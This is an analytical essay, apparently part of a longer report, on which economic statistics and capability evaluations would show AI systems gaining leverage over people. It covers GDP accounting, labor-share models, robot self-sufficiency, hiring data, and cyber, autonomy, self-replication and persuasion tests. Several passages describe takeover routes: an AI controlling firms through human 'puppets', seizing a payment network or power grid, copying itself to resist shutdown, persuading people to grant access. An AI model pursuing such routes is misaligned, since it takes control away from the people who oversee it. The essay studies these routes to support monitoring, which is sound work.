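### The dispute over AI and US growth

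There are few estimates of AI's share of output, but many of its contribution to US growth. For 2025, estimates of that contribution range from zero to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Most of the disagreement is about imported chips.

GDP counts only what is produced within a country. Statisticians add up all spending, including investment, and then subtract imports, because the spending total includes foreign goods. Suppose a company builds a data center for $100 million. Computing equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of an AI data center, so if all of it is imported, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million and GDP rises by $25 million. In this example, counting the investment without subtracting the imports would make AI's contribution to growth look four times as large as it is.

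Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related investment. Rubinton stands by the calculation but thinks it is probably the maximum, since it includes software and research unrelated to AI. Researchers at Goldman Sachs, who subtract imports, put the contribution for the year at "basically zero". Other estimates fall between these. The economic analyst Joseph Politano credits AI with 0.2 percentage points of the year's 2.2% growth, and Oliver Allen of the forecasting firm Pantheon told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors contributed 0.3 points of the 2.5% average over the first three quarters.

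The higher figures are also partly due to timing. Rubinton traces the story that AI was propping up the economy to early 2025, when companies were rushing to import goods ahead of new tariffs and growth looked weak. When total growth is close to zero, almost any contribution is a large percentage of it.

The estimates for 2026 are somewhat closer together. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports calculations by Soto and colleagues that AI investment, after imports, added 0.14 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026, a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth. Before imports, AI's contribution rose by a little over half, from 0.75 points to about 1.18, while the drag from imported equipment shrank from 0.61 points to 0.45. The net figure rose fivefold, more than AI's importance could have grown in one quarter, because it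 is a small difference between two larger numbers and moderate changes in them have a large effect on it.

Economists' estimates of AI spending's share of growth differ considerably, even when they subtract imports. Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters A and I* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo puts the share at about a quarter for the year to mid-2026, after subtracting imports. The Dutch bank ING gets 36% after subtracting imports. Without subtracting them, it gets 44% with a narrower definition of AI investment and 50% with a broader one.

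Statisticians subtract imports of AI equipment from GDP only to cancel spending they have already counted as investment. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported that these imports had taken 1.5 points off US growth in the third quarter, and mistakenly concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back. Investimenti Magazine's *AI, investimenti e importazioni* (2026), which uses the revised accounts for the same quarter, puts the amounts subtracted as imports and added as investment at nearly equal size.

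Revisions add noise. The BEA raised its estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.5% to 2.2% three months after the quarter ended. It first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4% (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026) and had raised that to 4.3% by November. Each revision is about as large as AI's estimated contribution to growth in the first quarter.

Better data would settle some of this, but AI's contribution to growth would still be an odd way to look for leverage, because it measures the change in investment. The five biggest American technology companies expect to spend about $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. If they spent the same amount every year after that, their investment would contribute nothing to growth, even as the data centers filled up and AI took over more work.

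Investment data are more useful as an early sign of capacity. Soto and colleagues order their indicators by when they expect a major new technology to affect them, with capabilities and costs first, then investment and adoption, and finally productivity and jobs. Data-center construction comes early even within the investment figures, because companies put up the building before they install the computers. Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence up to mid-2026 fits a building phase better than the beginning of widespread displacement. That is mildly reassuring about the present, though one would also expect a building phase before widespread displacement.

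### Why a falling share need not reassure

Suppose a good measure of AI's share existed, and that after rising for several years it began to fall. It would be natural to conclude that people were recovering their position. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, present a model in which this could be quite wrong. Output Y depends on physical capital K, human thinking H and AI software:

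Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

The function G combines human and artificial thinking, and F combines the result with physical capital, which includes chips and robots. Physical capital and thinking are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other, and income goes roughly to whatever is scarce.

If AI remains a tool that people must operate, AI software eventually becomes plentiful while human thinking stays scarce. AI's share of income rises at first and then declines toward zero, and people keep earning a substantial share. The pattern is similar if AI can do only some essential tasks without people, though the rise may last longer.

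If AI can do *every* essential task, its share may rise sharply for a time. Then chips and robots run short, and their owners collect nearly all the income. AI's share declines toward zero in this case too, but so does the share of income going to workers. Someone who tracked only AI's share would see it rise and fall in both cases, and might not be able to tell them apart. The workers' share would distinguish them.

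In the toy economy with inputs E and X, when the elasticity of substitution is 0.1, doubling the supply of E cuts its share of income from 4% to less than 0.01%. The share falls because E becomes so abundant that the last unit is worth almost nothing, but the economy is no better able to do without E altogether.

Growiec and colleagues' results are long-run tendencies in a simple model, without dates. The height of the peak depends partly on how many existing machines AI could operate. The AI share in their model covers only software, whereas Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP includes the rent on chips, so AI GDP might keep rising while the software share falls.

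None of these shares would show who made the decisions. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems manage their own earnings, perhaps with authority granted by their human managers or through human "puppets". The national accounts classify income by its legal owner, so a company that an AI controlled through a compliant director would look like any other company.

### Physical production

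If chips and robots become the scarce input, people will have leverage as long as making them takes human workers in factories, mines and power stations, because those workers can withhold their labor. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AI will depend on them. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within twenty years below 10%, gives a median of fifty years, and sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

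Part of Cotra and Lee's disagreement is about what holds robots back. Manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their brains, which AI research is improving quickly. Lee puts more weight on their bodies, especially hands, which need a fine sense of touch to pick something up without crushing it. A human body also lasts for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week may never pay for itself.

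Lee is sceptical partly because simpler machines have spread more slowly than expected. Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate, but they still haven't, and Lee can't say exactly why. Much of what technicians in chip factories know has never been written down, and Lee thinks that if those technicians all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

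They also have different numbers of robots in mind. Lee talks about a hundred million to a billion, and expects the expansion from a working prototype to take ten to twenty years. Cotra thinks millions of robot bodies could sustain a sizable AI population. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production annually, they would have made about ten million after a decade, but reaching a hundred million would take more than thirteen years. So even if both accepted the same production trend, they could still disagree about the date.

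Cotra and Lee agree more on what to watch. Cotra would like graphs of how good robotic hands are becoming and how many humanoids manufacturers build. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, Cotra would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer. Lee would also track cost and ease of repair, and would take a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign of having been wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do a lot of work if engineers redesigned equipment to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

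Lee pays special attention to humanoids because specialized robots may leave some essential tasks to people. A factory might automate 99% of a job and still need somebody to carry parts and fix breakdowns. Cotra would count any kind of automation, and suggests mapping the whole chain of AI production, from power stations to TSMC's chip factories, to see which tasks people still do. None of these measures would help much if advanced AI skipped conventional robots and developed small, self-replicating machines based on biology, which Cotra considers possible.

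Cotra most wants to know how many people it takes to keep existing AI systems running, and guesses that the number is tens of millions today. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers, and it would matter much less if everyone else refused to help. This count would be a better indicator of AI leverage than most output figures, but nobody has made one.

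Even careful output statistics could miss the point when AI first became able to run a sector without people. In an essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for any sector. At "adequacy", machines could keep producing something, however badly, if all the people left. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt production more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its work to systems that could barely do it. Production figures wouldn't reveal it either, because they measure what people and machines make together, not what either could make alone.

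## What labor statistics would show, and when

Labor statistics are a closer measure of people's leverage than output statistics, because they record who still gets hired and for how much. No agency publishes a figure for bargaining power, so anyone watching the economy-share route has to infer it from earlier changes, which each appear in a different statistic.

### From adoption to lost bargaining power

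A hypothetical insurance company has 100 claims handlers, 20 of whom leave each year. It buys an AI system, so a survey of business adoption would count it as an AI user. The handlers first have the system read documents and later let it draft decisions, a change that only records of AI use would reveal. With less work to do, the company replaces only 10 of the next 20 people who leave. Its hiring has halved, and after a year its staff is 10% smaller, though it hasn't dismissed anyone. The remaining handlers notice that the company makes less effort to keep them, and they accept smaller raises. If enough companies do the same, the labor share (the part of national income paid to workers) declines. Eventually the company could settle its claims even if the handlers went on strike. By then they would have lost their leverage, but no statistic would show when it happened.

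Hiring should weaken before employment and pay do. Employers can leave a vacancy unfilled at little expense, while layoffs require severance pay and damage goodwill, and employers rarely cut wages outright. Young people would feel the change first because they are looking for their first jobs. The labor share should move last because it averages over the whole economy, including firms that have changed nothing. This order isn't guaranteed. Companies may stop hiring in anticipation of AI that doesn't work yet, and an insurance start-up that uses AI from its first day may never employ claims handlers.

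In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a stress test of rapid AI adoption, Chen (2026) expects hiring freezes to come before other kinds of displacement. They are the hardest kind to detect, because no event marks a job that was never created. Goldman Sachs's count of announced AI layoffs, which runs from May 2023 to October 2026, leaves out hiring freezes and natural attrition (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026). Such counts are also erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-related job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Work can hardly have changed that much from month to month, but employers may have changed how often they blamed AI for job cuts.

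### Adoption is broad but shallow

About 25% of US business establishments used AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited by IBTimes UK. The share was above 60% in computing and publishing, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, which summarized a Fortune article on the same figures. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026) that surveys from 2024 and 2025 had already found that nearly half of US workers used AI.

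The Census Bureau's figure for AI use depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods and services. When it began asking about use in any business function, the share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* had concluded from answers to the old question that adoption had stalled. On the new question, the share has risen by about eight points in a year.

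Adoption surveys also count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has handed its accounts over to AI. Google's usage records give a better idea of how much people use AI in their work. *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (Richter, 2026) quotes the company's July analysis, which found some AI use in occupations that make up 88% of US employment. In the median occupation with any use, people used AI for 21% of tasks, and in only 3% of occupations did they use it for more than three quarters of tasks. The records cover only Google's products, so actual use is presumably greater.

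Firms report that AI has replaced little work. In the Census survey that Goldschlag summarizes, 44% of firms using AI said it augmented their workers, 10% said it replaced tasks and 11% said it created tasks. In early 2026, 18% of firms used AI, so less than 2% of all firms had replaced any tasks with it, and most of those had replaced only a "small number". More than 95% of firms reported no effect on their headcount, and the rest were split about equally between increases and decreases.

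### The Federal Reserve's assessment

Carollo and colleagues, four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, give the broadest recent overview. They compile figures on data-center investment, AI companies' revenues, prices and adoption, and review what other economists have found about jobs and productivity. They conclude that AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Most users depend on a few developers' closed models. Fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI choose open-source models, though these are gaining quickly on platforms that serve heavy users.

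Carollo and colleagues find small and somewhat mixed effects on jobs. AI appears to have affected people early in their careers and workers in a few narrow occupations, and they think most of the transition is still ahead. The clearest effects so far are on prices. Demand from data centers has made memory chips and similar goods more expensive, and software prices have risen too, enough to raise headline inflation.

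If AI were taking over much of people's work, output per hour should grow faster. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the increase to factors that predate generative AI, though they expect the technology to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting, which may help explain why few firms report cutting staff.

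The paper appeared on November 12, 2026, but most of its analysis was completed in June, so its assessment is best read as a description of the economy in the first half of the year.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records provide the strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies, to follow one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

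Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

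The gap comes from hiring, as at the insurance company. Firms have cut back on recruiting young workers into exposed occupations, but young workers already in those occupations are less likely to leave or lose their jobs than they were in 2022. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

The pattern also fits how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Young people's employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second, though newer usage records give mixed results for the second group.

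Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Interest rates began to rise sharply a few months before ChatGPT came out, which might have hurt the same occupations. But the gap is 18 percentage points whether or not they adjust for sensitivity to interest rates, and adjusting for remote work reduces it only to 15 points.

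Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation matters much more. It halves the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, that would explain part of the gap without AI, and the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

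Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaking by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, and this reversal was complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal.

One of the original results has weakened. If exposed young people happened to work for struggling companies, comparing occupations within the same company should make the gap disappear. In August 2025 this comparison gave a decline of about 11% for the most exposed fifth of occupations. With newer data and better occupation codes, it gives a decline of about 5%, which could easily be chance. The second most exposed fifth still shows a decline of about 12%.

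### Replications and null results

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, where it was indistinguishable from zero. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services, where one would expect AI to matter most. They differ mainly for education, health care and public administration, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think changes in the survey's population weights may account for part of the difference.

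Government payroll records offer a partial replication. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within states and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and some trends had already changed around the start of the pandemic. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this was because it was calculated over fewer workers, so the recovery didn't mean that the problem was over.

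Moder and Pommer find in *AI and the US labour market* that employment in occupations at high risk of substitution by AI fell by more than 4% between 2019 and 2025, while it grew by 13% in low-risk occupations. That period begins three years before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can't explain the whole shift.

Other researchers have not found that AI is reducing employment. A March note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reports no drop in job postings at firms or in industries that use more AI. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no clear link between AI and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* describes an OECD survey in which employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut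 staff. This may be partly because growing companies are quicker to buy new technology.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total. Tyler Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculates that if every job lost among young workers in the most exposed occupations had added one person to the unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022.

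AI has probably begun to reduce hiring of young people in some office jobs, though the size of the effect is uncertain. This is evidence that employers can replace some labor with AI, which the economy-share route requires. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems are gaining leverage, because any labor-saving technology could produce the same pattern.

### The labor share and "Ghost GDP"

In Growiec and colleagues' model, the labor share distinguishes an economy where AI remains a tool from one where it can do every essential task. The actual labor share is already at a record low. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that it was 52.8% of national income in the second quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. It stayed between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World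 War.

But the decline in labor's share of income began in 2001, long before generative AI. Economists have blamed offshoring, weaker unions and the growing profits of dominant companies, and Barr acknowledged that measurement problems account for some of it. He also said the fall had been especially steep over the past year, which coincides with the spread of AI. Yet AI could lower the labor share without replacing anyone, since the boom in data centers has greatly increased the profits of companies that make chips. AI layoffs are too few to explain much of the decline. Even if each of the 208,000 announced AI job cuts had removed $100,000 a year in pay, and nobody had found other work, the lost pay would total about $21 billion, or less than 0.1% of GDP.

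Chen argues that GDP and productivity could look healthy while household income weakens. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves money, but those workers then buy less from other firms, which respond to weaker sales by automating faster too. If new kinds of work appear quickly enough to offset this, labor's share of income holds up. Otherwise it settles at a lower level or, in the worst case, falls toward zero. By Chen's central estimate, the top fifth of US earners do about 59% of consumer spending. Many of them have the office jobs that AI can most easily affect, so losing relatively few of those jobs could reduce spending a lot.

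Chen uses the term "Ghost GDP" for the gap between growth in output and growth in total wages. If output grew by 4% and wages by 1%, the gap would be three percentage points, and productivity would look excellent. The gap is just the rate at which the labor share is falling, so the term adds less than its name suggests, but it is a useful reminder to read GDP alongside wages.

In a simplified version of the model, people spend 80 cents of each dollar they earn from work and 20 cents of each dollar they receive as owners. If the labor share falls from 60% to 50%, consumption falls from 56% of output to 50%. GDP can hold up only if someone else buys the missing 6% of output, such as companies building data centers or a government running a deficit. Without those buyers, GDP would weaken as well and the problem would be obvious.

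Chen presents the paper as a stress test, not a forecast, and treats the danger as separate from loss of control over AI. The exact tipping point deserves little weight, because the paper's stability equation implies that faster substitution of AI for labor steadies the economy, while Chen concludes the opposite. The less formal point, that GDP can grow strongly even if people no longer earn the resulting income, doesn't depend on that equation.

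### Delays and revisions

The fastest labor statistics tend to be the least detailed.

| Source | What it covers | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Share of firms using AI | Every two weeks, for a period less than a month earlier |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll survey | Total jobs by industry | Days after the month ends, then revised |
| Stanford dashboard based on ADP records | Young workers in exposed occupations | Monthly |
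| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs and pay by occupation | March or April of the following year |
| Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey | Detailed AI use and its effects on staff | About two years later; AI questions only in some years |

The monthly Current Population Survey covers more than 65,000 households, but Goldschlag considers it unsuitable for studying groups as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25. It also contains no questions about AI, so researchers have to guess from people's occupations who is affected. Only 10 to 15% of the firms contacted for the fast business survey respond.

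Revisions to the monthly jobs figures can be larger than AI's estimated effect on employment, so that effect would be invisible in the headline number. On December 4, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the country had lost 6,000 jobs in November. It also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000, an average of 39,000 a month. UA.News reports that Goldman Sachs used a model to estimate AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in June.

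### What flat labor data would mean

If hiring, employment and the labor share all stayed flat for another year, it would be reasonable to infer that AI had not replaced a large part of paid work, at least as of a few months earlier. The economy-share route would then be less likely to be far advanced.

Flat labor data would not be strong evidence about the following few years. A drag of 11,000 jobs a month is 132,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. If the annual loss tripled every year, it would be about 400,000 in the second year, which economists could still argue about, and more than 10 million in the fifth. Nobody has shown that losses will grow like that, but flat data in the first two years wouldn't rule it out.

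Flat employment could also hide a loss of control that had already happened. Suppose the law requires a person to sign every insurance decision, so a company keeps all 100 of its claims handlers. Each now approves 300 AI drafts a day and overrules two. The number of people on the payroll would stay the same, and wages might even rise. But after a few years the handlers may no longer know how to assess a claim themselves. For this sort of reason, Kulveit and colleagues want to measure the share of decisions that AI systems make, which no labor survey measures.

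As a hypothetical example, suppose flat data are 90% likely if the economy-share route is not under way and 60% likely if it is in its early years. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that it was under way should lower that estimate to about 14% after seeing flat data.

For the chokepoint route, those two probabilities would be almost equal, so the same data should barely change anyone's mind. The payment network might have employed a few dozen settlement staff, a number far smaller than the monthly revisions to national employment. More detailed tables might not help either, because the Census Bureau withholds figures that could reveal confidential information about individual firms, and data on a function with a single operator are among the most likely to be withheld.

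## What cyber, autonomy and persuasion evaluations reveal

Capability evaluations test what an AI system could do, and a developer can run them before anyone outside the company has used the system. On the chokepoint route, they should therefore give a much earlier signal than economic statistics, which record work that AI systems have already done. An AI trying to take over a payment network would need to break into computers, work for long periods without help or talk people into giving it access, and evaluators test all of these abilities.

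### From a score to a warning

Evaluators give a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and measure how often it succeeds. The developer then compares the score with a threshold in its safety framework, a document in which it lists the abilities it considers dangerous and promises a response if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary.

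The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model counts as "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, and it needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds an alert threshold below each level of concern, to leave some time before a model reaches that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one of the cyber alert thresholds in 2025.

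The thresholds are written in words rather than as scores, so someone has to decide whether succeeding on 70% of simulated attacks amounts to removing a bottleneck. The promised response can also change. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

In the best-known response to a cyber evaluation, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. The decision didn't depend on a threshold, and according to the model's system card, which describes its testing, Anthropic's safety framework had not required it. The scores worked as a warning because the company took them seriously. That reflects well on Anthropic's judgment in April, but it is little guarantee that future warnings will be heeded.

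Thresholds also become less informative once models cross them. OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its later models could become much better at hacking without triggering a new response until one reached Critical.

### Cyber: Mythos Preview

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software. A month later, the early fears of hacking were "looking overstated", according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), which described a more measured reaction among security specialists.

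Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in software. The other is exploiting it, which means working out how to use a known flaw to make the software do something its owner doesn't want.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of exploitation ability and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some commentators had called its equal, was about three months ahead.

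The commentators' mistake was understandable. Some had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the tests, so those tests couldn't show which was better. The gap became clear only on newer, harder benchmarks.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at *finding* flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the organizations were also searching much harder. That extra searching would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better at finding them.

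The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that runs almost everywhere, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that previous models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter.

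That advantage could still have large practical effects, because people spend much of their time checking what the models find. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes early adopters whose results depended on how well people directed the models and validated their output. This limits what such results show about AI leverage. A model that hacks very well under expert direction is a powerful tool for the expert, but an AI seeking leverage would have to direct the work itself.

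Simulated attacks come closer to testing that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, puts an AI agent on a simulated network and has it find and carry out a whole attack alone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these simulations. On one that imitates an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real networks would presumably be harder to attack.

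The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of the model soon completed all of AISI's simulations. It also reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability fell from eight months in November 2025 (almost threefold growth a year) to 4.7 months by February 2026 (nearly sixfold). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster pace. AISI couldn't say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

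### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. A benchmark could hardly have tested its ability to do this. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the effort at 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

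The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers count strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so breaking it gave no one power over anything. But computers use digital signatures to check that a software update comes from its maker, so a comparable weakness in a scheme already in use could expose many systems at once.

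The HAWK result is better evidence of ability than most test scores, because the model could not have memorized an answer that didn't exist yet. But it is a single success, so we can infer little from it about how often similar attempts fail. The warning also depended on luck, because the people who found the weakness happened to want to publish it.

Keeping a model private may restrict access to its capabilities only for a limited time. AISI found in 2026 that openly available models matched the cyber performance of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, though with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

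### Autonomy: how long a task can a model finish?

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of autonomy. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR recorded how long skilled people took over about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a few seconds to many hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form,

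P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour and a b close to 1, so it would succeed on about 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by the time people need for them, and the model itself may run for much less time.

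Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. If the horizon had been one hour a year earlier, that interval would imply a doubling time of anywhere from under two months to almost five. For Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, about the most its tasks could measure. Measuring better models will require new tasks, each of which takes a skilled person days to complete even once.

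Estimates of what AI agents can do depend heavily on how reliable the agents have to be. At the beginning of 2026, Bengio and colleagues said that agents could *reliably* complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, which sounds far less impressive than METR's figures from the same months.

An AI trying to seize a power grid might have only one chance, since a failed attempt would expose it. On the simplified curve with b at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has a 99% chance of success only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it suggests why a long time horizon need not make a model capable of carrying out such a plot. However, a system that can try a thousand times without anyone reacting needs only a small chance of success each time.

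AISI has also found that test results depend on how much computing power evaluators allow. Raising the limit changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. A score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, unless the model cheated.

### Autonomy: self-replication

An AI that could copy itself to other computers and keep those copies running would be much harder to switch off, which would weaken people's most obvious response to a threat. AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, divides this ability into obtaining the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), acquiring money and computing power, installing a working copy and keeping it running. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only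 9 on the hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the tests are simplified and cover each part of the process separately.

A model might pass tests of each step in a task and still fail the whole task. If replication took five consecutive steps and the model completed each one 60% of the time, it would succeed in about 8% of attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed in 59%. The ability to complete the whole task can therefore appear quite suddenly while scores on individual steps rise steadily, so those scores are the better early signal.

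*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It found two suitable studies, both from 2025. RepliBench suggested that models fell short of autonomous replication, while Pan and colleagues reported that some could already copy themselves. No model in either study replicated and sustained itself past realistic obstacles without human help.

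Developers also test whether models can automate AI research, which would affect how quickly every other ability improves.

### Persuasion: the large trials

An AI could also get access to a critical system by persuading someone to grant it. Kobi Hackenburg of AISI and colleagues ran the largest trials of AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group on a scale from 0 to 100.

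Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for candidates ahead of real elections. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either another person or GPT-4.

| Trial | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | About 16 points with the most persuasive combination of methods; 26 points among people who had disagreed |
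| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | About 4 points toward Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 points toward Trump among likely Harris voters |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 3,648 | About 10 points among voters who had favored the other side |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | 81% higher odds of agreement than with a human opponent, when the model had personal details |

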